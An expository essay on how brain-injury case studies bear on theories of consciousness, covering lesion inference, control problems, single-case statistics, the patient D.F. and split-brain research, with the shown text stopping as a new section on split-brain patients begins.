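# What brain-damage case studies can and cannot show about consciousness

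## How a brain injury becomes evidence about consciousness

A case study in neurology is a detailed report on one patient, or on a few patients described individually. Such reports have shaped ideas about the brain since the nineteenth century, when Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke found that injuries to particular places in the left half of the brain disturbed particular aspects of language. Writers on consciousness often discuss people with blindsight, who respond to objects they say they cannot see. They also discuss people whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, and people who lost large parts of the frontal lobes and apparently went on experiencing the world much as before. Neurologists call an area of damaged or removed brain tissue a lesion, whatever the cause. Philosophers and neuroscientists have used lesion cases both to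 support and to attack theories of consciousness.

### Being awake and being conscious of something

"Conscious" is used here in a philosophical sense, in which a mental state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone sees red or has a headache. Seth and Bayne (2022) acknowledge in *Theories of consciousness* that no definition gets much further without becoming circular. The word is also used for information that a person can reason with, act on and talk about. The philosopher Ned Block named this access consciousness, to distinguish it from felt experience, or phenomenal consciousness. The two usually occur together, and theorists disagree about whether one can occur without the other.

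Researchers also need to distinguish consciousness from wakefulness. Someone in a coma is neither awake nor aware. Someone in a vegetative state opens and closes their eyes in daily cycles and breathes unaided, but shows no outward sign of perceiving anything (though brain scans suggest that a few people with this diagnosis can follow an instruction to imagine playing tennis). Dreamers are asleep but conscious, and people woken from REM (rapid eye movement) sleep report a dream about 95% of the time. A person can also be awake, alert and talkative but lack one kind of experience, such as colour. Seth and Bayne call overall conditions like wakefulness, dreaming and sedation global states, and particular experiences, like the smell of coffee, local states. A lesion may abolish a local state without changing the global one, so a patient who provides evidence about a theory of colour experience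 may provide none about why anyone is conscious at all.

### What a lesion adds to a scan

Researchers usually study healthy brains at work with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood flow that accompany nerve cell activity. It shows which regions become busier while someone sees a face or feels a touch. A busier region may produce the experience, but it may equally prepare for it or react to it. Fellows (2012), in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*, gives the example of a gambler at a blackjack table who is working out the odds, remembering recent losses, imagining how to explain them at home, and sweating. A region that becomes active then might be involved in any of these. If people with damage to that region still gamble sensibly but no longer sweat, its role in sweating is much clearer.

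Face perception provides a real example. When people look at faces, both fMRI and electrodes inside the skull pick up activity across wide areas of the temporal and occipital lobes, at the sides and back of the brain, in both hemispheres. Yet electrical stimulation disrupts face perception only when surgeons apply it to one patch, the fusiform face area of the right hemisphere, and damage to that patch can leave people unable to recognise faces. Much of the recorded activity therefore seems to accompany seeing a face without contributing to it. In *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back…?*, Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) conclude more generally that lesions offer strong causal evidence and imaging offers less direct evidence.

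Philosophers put the difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A region is necessary for an experience if the experience cannot occur without it, and sufficient if the right activity there is enough to produce the experience. An experimenter would test sufficiency by producing the activity and looking for the experience, and necessity by removing the activity and seeing whether the experience disappears. A stroke removes activity in roughly this way, by accident. Patients can also provide evidence against a claim of sufficiency. The review *Illuminating consciousness* points out that some people in a vegetative state have a working brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, so a working brainstem cannot be enough for consciousness.

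A part of the body can be necessary for consciousness without being where experience happens. The heart is one example, since nobody stays conscious without a heartbeat. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch class the heartbeat and certain nuclei in the midbrain as enabling factors of experience. They define the neural correlates of consciousness separately, as the smallest set of brain mechanisms that are together sufficient for a given experience while the enabling factors stay constant. A lesion that abolishes an experience may have destroyed part of its correlate or only something the correlate depends on, and an observer sees the same loss in both cases.

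### The inference from loss and the inference from preservation

Researchers argue from patients to theories in one of two ways. In the inference from loss, a patient has lost both a part of the brain and an experience, and the researcher concludes that the part was necessary for the experience. In the inference from preservation, a patient has lost a part of the brain but still has the experience, and the researcher concludes that the part was not necessary.

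Damage to the lower outer surface of the occipital lobe can take away a person's experience of colour while leaving them awake and otherwise sighted, which is a good reason to think that the cortex there is necessary for experiencing colour. The same reasoning is less reliable when the person loses consciousness as a whole. Among people still in a vegetative state a year after a head injury, 98% have damage to the rear part of the corpus callosum, whose fibres connect the back of the cortex. Boly and colleagues count this in favour of the view that the back of the cortex supports consciousness. That is a large inference, because the fibres are not the cortex itself, and a blow hard enough to tear them usually damages other parts of the brain too.

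The inference from preservation looks stronger because a necessity claim, as the term is used in this debate, means that nobody has experience *E* without a working region *R*. No number of patients who lost both *R* and *E* can prove such a claim, since the next patient might be different, but one patient who has *E* without *R*, called a counterexample case, disproves it. For example, Boly and colleagues mention in passing that people remain conscious after damage to the insula, or to the medial temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain.

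Another advantage of the inference from preservation is that damage outside *R* doesn't weaken it. Injuries seldom keep to anatomical boundaries, and when someone loses consciousness, any extra damage is a rival explanation for the loss. But if someone remains conscious without *R* and some of its neighbouring regions, *R* was still dispensable.

The argument is valid, but its premises need support. One premise is that *R* is completely gone. A surviving part may be enough to do what the whole region did, and the dispute over patients with frontal damage is partly about how much tissue their surgeons left. Another premise is that the patient is conscious in the relevant way, which other people have to judge from the outside.

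The remaining premise is that the theory under attack makes a universal claim about *R*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) gives several reasons to doubt that anyone should make such a claim. After an injury, the brain may reorganise, with changes in its connections that lead surviving tissue to take over or alter functions. The "visual" cortex of blind people comes to handle sounds, numbers and language. Healthy brains also have spare capacity. Suppose either of two regions, *A* and *B*, is enough for a certain experience. A patient missing only *A* will still have the experience, as will a patient missing only *B*, so a researcher who applies the inference from preservation to each of them will wrongly conclude that neither region matters. Only a patient missing both would reveal the mistake. Birds, whose brains follow a different anatomical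 plan, may be conscious without having *R* at all.

A defender of *R* can therefore weaken the claim from "nobody can be conscious without *R*" to "healthy human brains use *R* to be conscious". One counterexample does not refute the weaker claim. But if the theory is about what consciousness is, and not merely how healthy brains usually achieve it, the process it equates with consciousness must also occur in the patient, and its defenders must explain where.

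### What the theories lead one to expect

Most theories of consciousness start from a process, and their proponents then look for brain tissue that could carry it out. In *Underwhelming force*, Kozuch (2021) reasons that if a certain process makes mental states conscious, some area or network must perform it, which he calls an integral area. Nobody yet knows which areas are integral, so researchers work with the most likely candidates, called potential integral areas. If the theory is right and the candidates are well chosen, damage to them should sometimes cause deficits in consciousness of the kind the theory predicts.

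Kozuch focuses on higher-order theories, developed by the philosopher David Rosenthal and others. On these theories, a mental state, such as seeing a dot move, becomes conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state. Most proponents look for these higher-order representations in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, because it helps people monitor and judge their own mental states. If they are right, severe damage there should take away much of conscious vision even though the visual areas still work. Kozuch argues that a slight loss after severe damage would not support the theory.

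Global workspace theories hold that the brain runs many specialised processes without consciousness, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among them, so that the person can remember it, report it and act on it. Bernard Baars proposed the idea as a psychological model in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues turned it into a theory about neurons with long-range connections. In his part of Mudrik, Boly and colleagues' *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025), Dehaene describes the workspace as a redundant network that spans parietal as well as prefrontal areas. He calls it an error to equate the workspace with the prefrontal cortex, though defenders and critics alike often associate the two. On his description, a small lesion within the network should have little effect. Damage should matter if it is wide enough to stop the broadcasting,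 or if it cuts a sensory area off from the network, since that area could then go on processing signals without the person being aware of them.

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory places visual experience earlier and further back in the brain. For about a tenth of a second after an image appears, signals travel forward through the visual areas, which extract features such as colour and motion. Higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, and this recurrent processing organises the features into a scene. Lamme thinks this exchange within visual cortex is enough for seeing, and that frontal regions handle attending to what one sees and reporting it. Damage to visual cortex should therefore remove visual experience, while frontal damage should leave it intact even in patients who can no longer report it.

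Tononi's integrated information theory equates consciousness with a system's causal power over itself. Φ (phi) measures, roughly, how much information the whole system generates beyond what its parts generate separately. Proponents expect Φ to be highest in a "posterior hot zone" of parietal, temporal and occipital cortex, so damage there should affect consciousness most and frontal damage much less. They expect damage to the cerebellum to have little effect because, although it has four to five times as many neurons as the cortex, those neurons sit in modules that barely interact.

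All these theories are mainly about the cortex, as Mudrik and colleagues acknowledge. Others, including Björn Merker and Mark Solms, focus on the brainstem. Their views draw on work by Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun, who showed in 1949 that electrically stimulating a network in the brainstem switched a cat's cortex into its waking pattern of activity. *When does consciousness arise?*, a paper that defends a subcortical model, reports that damage to this network produces coma, while even severe lesions confined to the cortex do not abolish wakefulness or emotional responses. If the brainstem generates a basic form of feeling by itself, small lesions there should end all experience and large cortical losses should spare some of it. Coma after brainstem damage cannot settle the matter, because cortical theorists also expect it, since they count the brainstem among the enabling factors for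 consciousness. A person who has lost most of the cortex and still seems to feel would be more telling evidence.

Evidence from healthy people has not settled which theory is right. Proponents of global workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed on rival predictions in advance and helped to test them on 256 people, using fMRI and recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity. The results, published as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, substantially challenged central claims of both theories. Evidence from a well-chosen patient could therefore still favor one theory over another, although Seth and Bayne caution that a single finding seldom confirms or defeats a theory.

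### The steps from patient to theory

A patient may say after a stroke that the world has turned grey. A researcher has to answer five questions before using this case to draw conclusions about colour experience in general.

1. What did the injury damage? Lesions are often larger than the region under study, and their causes differ. If the stroke also destroyed tissue next to the presumed colour area, the neighbouring tissue may explain the greyness.

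2. What changed? The patient may have lost the experience of colour, or the ability to tell colours apart, or only the words for them. Researchers look for a dissociation, in which one ability is impaired while another is spared. Fellows warns that an easy task and a hard one can produce a false dissociation, because a patient with a single mild impairment may pass the one and fail the other.

3. Compared with what? The ideal comparison is the patient's baseline, meaning the abilities and brain organisation that the patient had before the injury, but hardly anyone has a record of it. Paralysis of half the body is so far outside the normal range that this scarcely matters. Self-control and social behaviour vary a good deal among healthy people, and there an oddity in a patient may be older than the lesion.

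4. How did anyone judge the experience? Because experience is private, deciding whether someone else is conscious is always an inference, as the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* puts it. Usually the evidence is what the patient says and does, and it can mislead. Some people with severe loss of colour vision are unaware that they have lost anything, so the absence of a complaint does not establish that experience is intact.

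5. Is the patient typical? People differ in how their brains are organised and in how they recover. Publication adds a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the patients who reach the journals are not like the others with the same damage; *Different diseases, same circuits*, a review of rare causes of coma, warns that isolated reports may reflect such biases. An unusual brain is a serious problem for the inference from loss, which generalises from the patient to everyone. For the inference from preservation it is a problem of another sort. One unusual brain is enough to refute the claim that nobody can be conscious without the region, but it leaves open whether everyone else depends on it.

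## The missing controls

To study what a piece of brain tissue does, an experimenter could in principle measure the abilities of a large group of healthy people, damage the tissue in a randomly chosen half, and measure everyone again. Nobody would permit this experiment, but it shows which controls are missing when an injury is accidental.

In random assignment, a coin toss decides who receives the lesion, so in a large group the two halves start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Measuring everyone before the lesion gives each person a baseline. The uninjured half are the controls. A control is a person or condition that differs only in the factor under study, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to that factor. Controls also show what would have happened without the lesion, such as the improvement people usually make when they take a test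 a second time.

Some kinds of people injure their brains more often than others. Fellows imagines a study in which patients whose frontal lobes were damaged in accidents turn out to be unusually impulsive. Perhaps healthy frontal lobes restrain impulses, but impulsive people may also hit their heads more often, in which case the patients were impulsive before they were injured. Their earlier temperament is a confound, a second factor that varies with the one under study and could explain the result instead. Medication is another confound, because many patients take anti-seizure drugs, which can affect attention, and their healthy controls do not.

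Doctors don't know in advance who will have a stroke, so the baseline is usually missing too, and researchers have to find a comparison group afterwards. The easiest people to recruit, healthy undergraduates, are usually younger and better educated than the patients. For some purposes the best controls are people with injuries elsewhere in the brain. Fellows quotes a 1944 lecture by Gordon Holmes, a neurologist who studied soldiers with head wounds in the First World War. Holmes compared the physiologist, who can choose and control experiments, to a builder with cut stones, and the physician to a mason working with rubble.

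An accidental brain injury leaves researchers without two comparisons: the patient before the injury, and similar people without it. They can at least approximate the second by testing healthy people, and they often use it in place of the first to estimate how the injury changed the patient. This works better the more alike healthy people are.

### How much healthy brains differ

Neuropsychologists who generalise from one patient to everyone assume that healthy people share the same basic mental architecture. Bartolomeo, Seidel Malkinson and de Vito (2017), in *Botallo's error, or the quandaries of the universality assumption*, collect evidence that brains vary more than this assumption might suggest. Even identical twins have different cortical folds. In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues used fMRI to chart which regions of each person's brain become active together, and found that they could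 identify individuals in a large group from these patterns alone. The networks linking the frontal and parietal lobes were the most distinctive. This complicates the study of consciousness, because these regions are among those its theorists argue about most.

Some of the variation comes from experience. In people who can read, a patch of cortex on the left side responds specifically to written words, and it lies next to an area that responds to faces. In people who cannot read, the same patch responds strongly to faces, tools and checkerboards. As people learn to read, their response to faces shrinks slightly in the left hemisphere and grows substantially in the right. A lesion to that patch might impair face perception more in someone who never went to school than in someone who did, and a researcher who didn't ask about schooling could wrongly attribute the difference to the lesion.

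An individual's anatomy can matter in a simple pencil test. When healthy people mark the middle of a horizontal line, they tend to put it slightly too far left. Patients with neglect, who fail to notice things on their left after damage to the right hemisphere, put it too far right. Michel Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues used a type of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres to measure a tract connecting the frontal and parietal lobes, the second branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus. Healthy people with a larger tract in the right hemisphere made larger errors to the left. The three people who erred to the right all had a larger tract in the left hemisphere. Bartolomeo and colleagues accept that this is only a correlation and that reading habits also influence where people put the mark, but they think the anatomy probably explains much of the difference.

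Suppose one of those three people later has a small stroke in the right hemisphere. A neurologist asks them to bisect a line, sees an error to the right, and concludes that the stroke has disturbed their attention to the left. But the error may have been just as large before the stroke. This mistake is most likely when the supposed deficit is mild, since patients with severe neglect miss the middle by far more than healthy people do.

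A difference in the brain that predates the injury can also make a region look dispensable. Most people rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language, but some, left-handers more often than right-handers, rely partly or mostly on the right. Stephanie Forkel and colleagues found that, among people who had lost language abilities after damage to the left hemisphere, those with a larger language tract in the undamaged right hemisphere recovered better. Their right tracts may have grown after the injury, or they may always have divided language more evenly between the hemispheres. Bartolomeo and colleagues suspect that pre-existing differences explain at least part of the effect. If so, a patient who speaks fluently after a large left-hemisphere lesion may never have depended much on the lost tissue, and that fluency is weak evidence about people who do depend on it.

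Bartolomeo and colleagues propose partly making up for the missing baseline by comparing the undamaged parts of a patient's brain with norms from large collections of healthy scans, such as the Human Connectome Project. A patient whose intact hemisphere looked very unusual would be a poor guide to the average person but would still help show how much people vary. However, the two hemispheres of a healthy brain are not mirror images, so the intact one is an imperfect record of what the other was like before the damage.

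### One patient against a small group

Researchers usually compare the patient's test score with the scores of healthy people. For a long time many did this with a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the patient's score and the control group's average. Suppose five controls average 50 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and the patient scores 30, which is a z-score of −2. In a normal distribution about 2% of people fall below that point, so the one-tailed p-value, which counts only scores lower than the patient's, is about 0.02. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the patient has a deficit.

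This calculation treats the average and standard deviation of five people as if they were those of the whole healthy population. Small samples underestimate the population's standard deviation more often than they overestimate it, so the method makes too many patients look abnormal. In 1998 John Crawford and David Howell popularised a better test among neuropsychologists, which biologists already used for single specimens. It treats the patient as a sample of one:

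t = (x − M) / (S√((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the patient's score, M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the controls, and n is the number of controls. The square root allows for uncertainty about the mean. A single healthy person's score varies around the true mean with variance S², and the mean of n controls varies around it with variance S²/n. The variance of the difference between them is therefore S²(n + 1)/n. The researcher compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution because S is also an estimate.

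For the patient above, the denominator is 10 × √(6/5), or about 10.95, and t is −20/10.95, or about −1.83. With 4 degrees of freedom, the one-tailed p-value is about 0.07, so the deficit is no longer statistically significant. The p-value is also an estimate of the proportion of healthy people who would score lower than this patient, here about 7%. With nine controls and the same mean and standard deviation, the p-value would have been just below the 0.05 threshold.

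Adding controls helps only up to a point. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real deficit. In *The R package singcar*, a guide to software for single-case statistics, Rittmo and McIntosh calculate the power for a patient whose true deficit is two standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. With 16 controls, it is 58%. Beyond 15 controls, each extra person adds less than half a percentage point, and even an unlimited number would give only about 64%. Extra controls show more precisely where the healthy range lies, but they don't make it narrower, and some healthy people score two standard deviations below average. In *The problem of power in single-case neuropsychology*, McIntosh describes these limits on power as hard ones. Testing the patient several times, on several tasks that depend on the same ability, is a better use of effort than recruiting many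 more controls.

Low power is a particular problem for claims that an ability has survived. Even with 16 controls, a patient with the deficit just described would pass as normal about 42% of the time. So a patient whose performance "did not differ significantly" from the controls' may still have lost a good deal of the ability. The inference from preservation often depends on such results.

Many claims of dissociation do too, since the conventional criterion counts an ability as spared if the patient's score is within normal limits. If the cut-off is 1.65 standard deviations below average, a patient who scores 1.7 below on recognising objects and 1.5 below on grasping them counts as impaired on the first and normal on the second, though the scores hardly differ. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, simulated such comparisons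 and found that the conventional criterion often attributes a dissociation to healthy people. They also require the gap between the patient's two scores, each expressed in standard deviations, to be unusually large compared with the same gap in the controls. This reduces the false alarms, although Rittmo and McIntosh warn that one common test of the gap becomes unreliable in patients who are severely impaired on both tasks. In one simulation, that test found false dissociations in as many as 35% of cases.

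### The re-examination of patient D.F.

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater poisoned a 34-year-old woman, and the lack of oxygen damaged her brain. D.F., as researchers call her, can see colours and textures fairly well, but she has visual form agnosia, which means she cannot recognise objects by their shape, or even tell a square block from an oblong one of the same area.

Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues found that D.F. did much better when she acted on objects than when she had to judge them. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes three kinds of test from the 1990s. D.F. could not report the angle of a slot, but when she reached out to post a card through it, her hand began turning the right way as soon as it moved. She could not show the width of a block with her finger and thumb, but when she reached to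 pick it up, she opened them wider for wider blocks, as other people do. She also placed her fingers at stable points on irregular, pebble-like shapes that she could not tell apart.

Goodale and Milner made the case of D.F. a main support for their 1992 theory of two visual systems. In this theory, a ventral stream from the visual cortex to the temporal lobe produces conscious perception of objects, and a dorsal stream from the visual cortex to the parietal lobe guides actions. D.F. had apparently lost the ventral stream and kept the dorsal one. If so, her brain processes shape well enough to control her hand without giving her any experience of shape, which is why she often appears in discussions of consciousness.

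Marc Himmelbach, Rebekka Boehme and Hans-Otto Karnath thought that the original studies had not provided an adequate standard for claiming that D.F.'s grasping was normal. According to Jarrett's *Doubts cast on the influential dual-stream theory of visual processing* (2012), the early conclusions about D.F. were drawn without comparing her with people her own age. Himmelbach's team gave the three kinds of test to 20 healthy women with an average age of 36.5 and compared their results with D.F.'s published scores.

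D.F. was still much worse at judging shapes than at acting on them, but her actions were not entirely normal. She opened her hand for the rectangular blocks about as accurately as the controls, but she chose worse grasping points on the pebble-like shapes and was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card. Jarrett describes the results as a severe impairment of reaching and grasping. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, describe the impairments as slight and point out that D.F. meets Crawford and Garthwaite's criterion for a strong dissociation, in which a patient is impaired on both tasks but far more on one than the other. A classical dissociation would require normal performance on one of them.

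Whitwell and colleagues, who defend the theory, then pooled several studies of how D.F. picked up blocks that she was looking at directly. They measured how steeply the opening of her hand increased with the width of the block. Her slopes were significantly shallower than those of controls, a modest deficit that the comparison with the 20 women had not shown. When she estimated the widths by hand, her slopes were close to zero, and the gap between the two tasks was far larger than in any control. These results are consistent with the claim that D.F. acts on shapes much better than she perceives them, but not with the stronger claim that she acts on them normally.

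Himmelbach's comparison has weaknesses too. The 20 women did the tests about two decades after D.F., in another laboratory, so brain damage was not the only difference between them and her. The team also criticised the original tests for recording too little about D.F.'s movements. Without details such as peak speed, no one can tell whether she got her results by moving slowly and carefully.

Comparing D.F. with healthy controls also cannot explain why she performs slightly worse. She may be missing help that the ventral stream normally gives to the dorsal stream, or her dorsal stream may itself be damaged. There is evidence for both. D.F. cannot scale her grip to a block that was removed two seconds earlier, though healthy people can do this after 30 seconds. When asked to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and her errors were usually about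 90 degrees. Milner attributes these failures to the loss of the ventral stream, and says that the theory predicted the first failure but not the second.

In D.F.'s dorsal stream, scans show damage to the left parietal lobe and thinned cortex in both parietal lobes (Hesse, Ball and Schenk, *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, 2014). Nearly all the visual areas examined were thinner in D.F. than in healthy people of her age (Schenk and Hesse, *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?*, 2017). Whitwell and colleagues agree that she has dorsal damage, and attribute to it her large errors when she points at things away from the centre of her gaze. They also report that the area most concerned with grasping remains active when she picks things up.

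Some of the arguments about D.F. concern experimental conditions, which researchers can control, unlike her injury. Thomas Schenk used a mirror to show D.F. a block where there was none, so she touched nothing when she tried to grasp it. Her grip no longer matched the width of the block. Schenk concluded that she normally makes up for poor vision by using what she feels when she touches an object to adjust her next grasp. Whitwell and colleagues objected that Schenk had removed both information about the block's size and contact with any object. They thought that a person who touches nothing is only miming a grasp, and healthy people's grips in this situation do resemble their deliberate estimates of width. So they put a real block of constant width behind the mirror while varying the width of the visible one. D.F. scaled her grip well, even though touch gave her no information about the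 visible block. When they let her pick up each block straight after estimating its width, her estimates did not improve. These results are good evidence against Schenk's explanation.

Another of Schenk's experiments is harder to dismiss. Judging a shape and grasping it differ in purpose, but they usually also require different kinds of spatial information. *Sharing the World*, a 2025 paper on the social side of consciousness, describes how D.F. could say which of two dots was nearer to her finger but had trouble saying which was nearer to a cross. Both are perceptual judgements, so her difficulty may lie more in relating objects to one another, whatever the task, than in perception as opposed to action. To separate the two explanations, researchers need tasks that vary the purpose while holding the spatial information constant.

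Himmelbach's team concluded that D.F.'s case alone does not firmly support the theory. Whitwell and colleagues reply that the theory never depended on D.F. alone, since it also draws on studies of monkeys, brain scans and other patients. The known patient most similar to D.F. is J.S., who has damage in a similar part of the brain and is also worse at recognising shapes than at grasping them. But J.S. is clearly worse at grasping than healthy people. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Can Stumble When They Make Conclusions from Examining Single Patients*, Himmelbach says that independent replication is especially difficult in this kind of research because another team is very unlikely to find a patient with nearly the same characteristics.

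Later studies have used larger control groups, but even a carefully controlled study can leave considerable doubt about how unusual one person is. Rittmo and McIntosh reanalyse an experiment on the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. The researchers expected D.F. to be less prone to the illusion when she had to judge size by sight. She scored 0.03 on their scale, while the 28 controls averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The Crawford and Howell test gave a p-value of 0.048, which means that about 5% of healthy people would be expected to show a weaker illusion than she does, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 1% to 12%.

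### Testing before and after surgery

Planned operations let researchers measure a real baseline. A psychologist can test a patient and scan their brain before a surgeon removes a tumour, then do both again afterwards. Each patient serves as their own control. Someone who has always marked the middle of a line too far to the right will do so in both sessions, so researchers won't mistake the error for an effect of the surgery.

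Such a study still needs a comparison group. Patients may improve because they have seen the test before, or get worse because of swelling, tiredness or new medication. Researchers can estimate these effects by also testing patients who have a similar operation elsewhere in the brain. Patients aren't randomly assigned to operations, but this matters much less when their baseline has been measured.

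The greater difficulty is that these patients need surgery because their brains are already abnormal. A low-grade glioma, which is a slow-growing tumour, can cause the brain to move functions away from the affected tissue over years. Bartolomeo and colleagues warn of this, and add that it is uncertain how much of the tissue around a tumour is malfunctioning. If a patient sees or speaks as well after the operation as before, the removed tissue was not needed for those abilities at the time of surgery. It may have been needed years earlier, and may still be needed in other people.

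Epilepsy creates similar problems. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum of split-brain patients to treat severe seizures. They removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides for the same reason, which left him unable to form new memories. Years of seizures, especially from childhood, can change how a brain is organised, including which hemisphere handles language. An operation that stops the seizures may also improve a patient's concentration, which can hide a loss caused by the missing tissue. A test before surgery therefore gives a baseline for judging the operation's effects, but not a baseline for a healthy brain. A clear new deficit immediately after surgery is good evidence that the operation disrupted something the patient was using, but the absence of a deficit is harder to interpret.

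Surgeons sometimes wake a patient during an operation to find and spare the tissue needed for speech. This lets researchers test the same person with and without a disruption, minutes apart. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues briefly inactivated the second branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus in a patient's right hemisphere while he was bisecting lines, and his marks moved far to the right, as they do in severe neglect. Because he was his own control, an old habit cannot explain the shift. However, he was left-handed, and fMRI had shown that his right hemisphere handled part of his language, so his attention networks might also have been unusual. The result became much more persuasive when Giuseppe Vallar and colleagues reproduced it in several right-handed patients.

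## Damage is rarely confined to the part under study

Good controls can show that an injury changed a patient, but not which part of the damage was responsible. Injuries usually destroy several brain structures at once. Many follow an illness that had already altered the brain, and surviving tissue keeps changing for years afterwards. Researchers also sometimes misjudge how much tissue a patient has lost.

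### Blood vessels and passing fibres

Many lesion studies rely on stroke patients. In most strokes a clot blocks an artery, and tissue dies wherever that artery was the main blood supply. These regions do not match the borders between functional areas. The posterior cerebral artery, for example, supplies much of the visual cortex, the underside of the temporal lobe and the splenium (the rear end of the corpus callosum). People who lose colour vision after a stroke in this territory often also lose part of their visual field and the ability to recognise faces. A researcher studying one such patient cannot tell which part of the lesion caused the loss of colour vision. Studying more patients does not fully solve this problem, because their strokes tend to follow the same vessels and destroy the same neighbouring areas together.

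A lesion can also cut fibres that pass through the damaged area between other regions. In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* (1981), Roger Sperry uses reading as an example. People can lose the ability to read after damage to the angular gyrus, an area of the left parietal lobe, or after a lesion that leaves the angular gyrus intact but cuts it off from the visual cortex.

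In 1892, the French neurologist Jules Dejerine described a disorder in which a stroke in the left posterior cerebral artery destroys both the left visual cortex and the splenium, which carries visual information between the hemispheres. The patient can then see only with the right visual cortex, and its output cannot reach the language areas on the left. Such people can write a sentence and then fail to read it back. A researcher who knew only about the damage to the left visual cortex might conclude that it stores knowledge of written words, but the patient still has that knowledge and has lost only the route to it from the eyes.

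### Cutting the corpus callosum

Surgery usually does more precise damage than a stroke. In a callosotomy, a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. Some surgeons have also cut smaller bundles that join the hemispheres, such as the anterior commissure, in an operation called a commissurotomy. The date of the damage is known, the cut doesn't follow a blood vessel, and the cortex on both sides survives, so split-brain patients look like some of the cleanest lesion cases in neurology.

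The operation seemed at first to have hardly any effect, and when Andrew Akelaitis tested patients extensively in the early 1940s, he found no consistent symptoms. Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found out why in the 1960s, when they tested patients in Los Angeles by sending information to one hemisphere at a time. Each hemisphere receives sight from the opposite half of the visual field and touch from the opposite hand, which it also mostly controls. In most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. The experimenter asks the patient to stare at a central point and flashes a word or picture to one side, too briefly for the patient to look across.

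A split-brain patient can name a picture that appears on the right. If it appears on the left, the patient typically denies having seen anything but can pick out the matching object with the left hand. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a famous patient, Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and could not explain why. Touch produces similar results. The psychologist Michael Miller describes patients who cannot name a comb in their left hand but run it through their hair when asked to use it (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*).

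Sperry (1977) concluded in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* that the operation leaves "two separate realms of subjective awareness", one in each hemisphere. He acknowledged that he had no firm proof. Part of his evidence was that patients sometimes shook their heads in disgust at their own spoken answers when only the right hemisphere had the information to know the answer was wrong.

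Boly and colleagues point to a link between the vegetative state and damage to the rear of the corpus callosum. Split-brain patients lose that part too, yet they are awake, conscious and able to talk, whether they have one stream of consciousness or two. Its loss therefore cannot cause the vegetative state on its own.

### Epilepsy and the undamaged hemisphere

The epilepsy that leads to a callosotomy became an issue when Sperry and Gazzaniga found that the disconnected right hemisphere could understand spoken words and read simple printed ones. Neurologists had thought it incapable of either, and the surgeon Joseph Bogen withdrew his name from the first papers on language because the claim went so strongly against accepted doctrine. Eran Zaidel later used a contact lens that blocked half of the visual field, so that patients could look at material for as long as they liked with one hemisphere.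 He tested two patients on a vocabulary test, and their right hemispheres scored at mental ages of 11 and 16, only two years below their left hemispheres. (Sperry described these two as his best cases, so other patients may have understood less.)

The finding that the right hemisphere can read was puzzling because people who lose the language areas of the left hemisphere often cannot understand words, even though their right hemisphere is intact. Some critics suggested that years of epilepsy, or the disease that caused it, had shifted language to the right hemispheres of Sperry's patients. If so, their brains are a poor guide to other people's.

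Sperry suspected that the stroke patients were the misleading ones. He proposed that two connected hemispheres work as a single unit, so damage on the left also disrupts the right, which can use its own language abilities only after a surgeon cuts the connection. He found some support in the few patients who had had a whole hemisphere removed. He also noted that split-brain patients had much milder neglect than one would expect from cases of damage on one side.

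Diaschisis, a term Constantin von Monakow introduced, is a loss of function in undamaged tissue that has lost its normal input from a damaged region. In the standard example, a large stroke in one cerebral hemisphere often reduces blood flow and energy use in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which the stroke did not touch. An ordinary structural scan would not reveal this, because the tissue is still there. Diaschisis may fade over weeks or months, which is one reason a patient's abilities soon after an injury can differ from those a year later. Sperry proposed a lasting effect of the same general kind.

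Studies of split-brain patients alone cannot show whether Sperry or his critics were right, because the patients had epilepsy as well as the operation. The two explanations are also compatible. If Sperry was right, a person with a left-hemisphere stroke can lose an ability that the intact right hemisphere could still support, so the inference from loss overstates the importance of the destroyed tissue. If the critics were right, the inference from preservation fails in split-brain patients, because their right hemispheres could do things that most people's cannot.

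### One stream of consciousness or two

Some of Sperry's contemporaries doubted that the operation divides the mind. They thought a single self survived in the left hemisphere, or depended on the brainstem, which the surgeon leaves intact. Patients also behave normally in everyday life and say they feel unchanged. The dispute revived when Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut.

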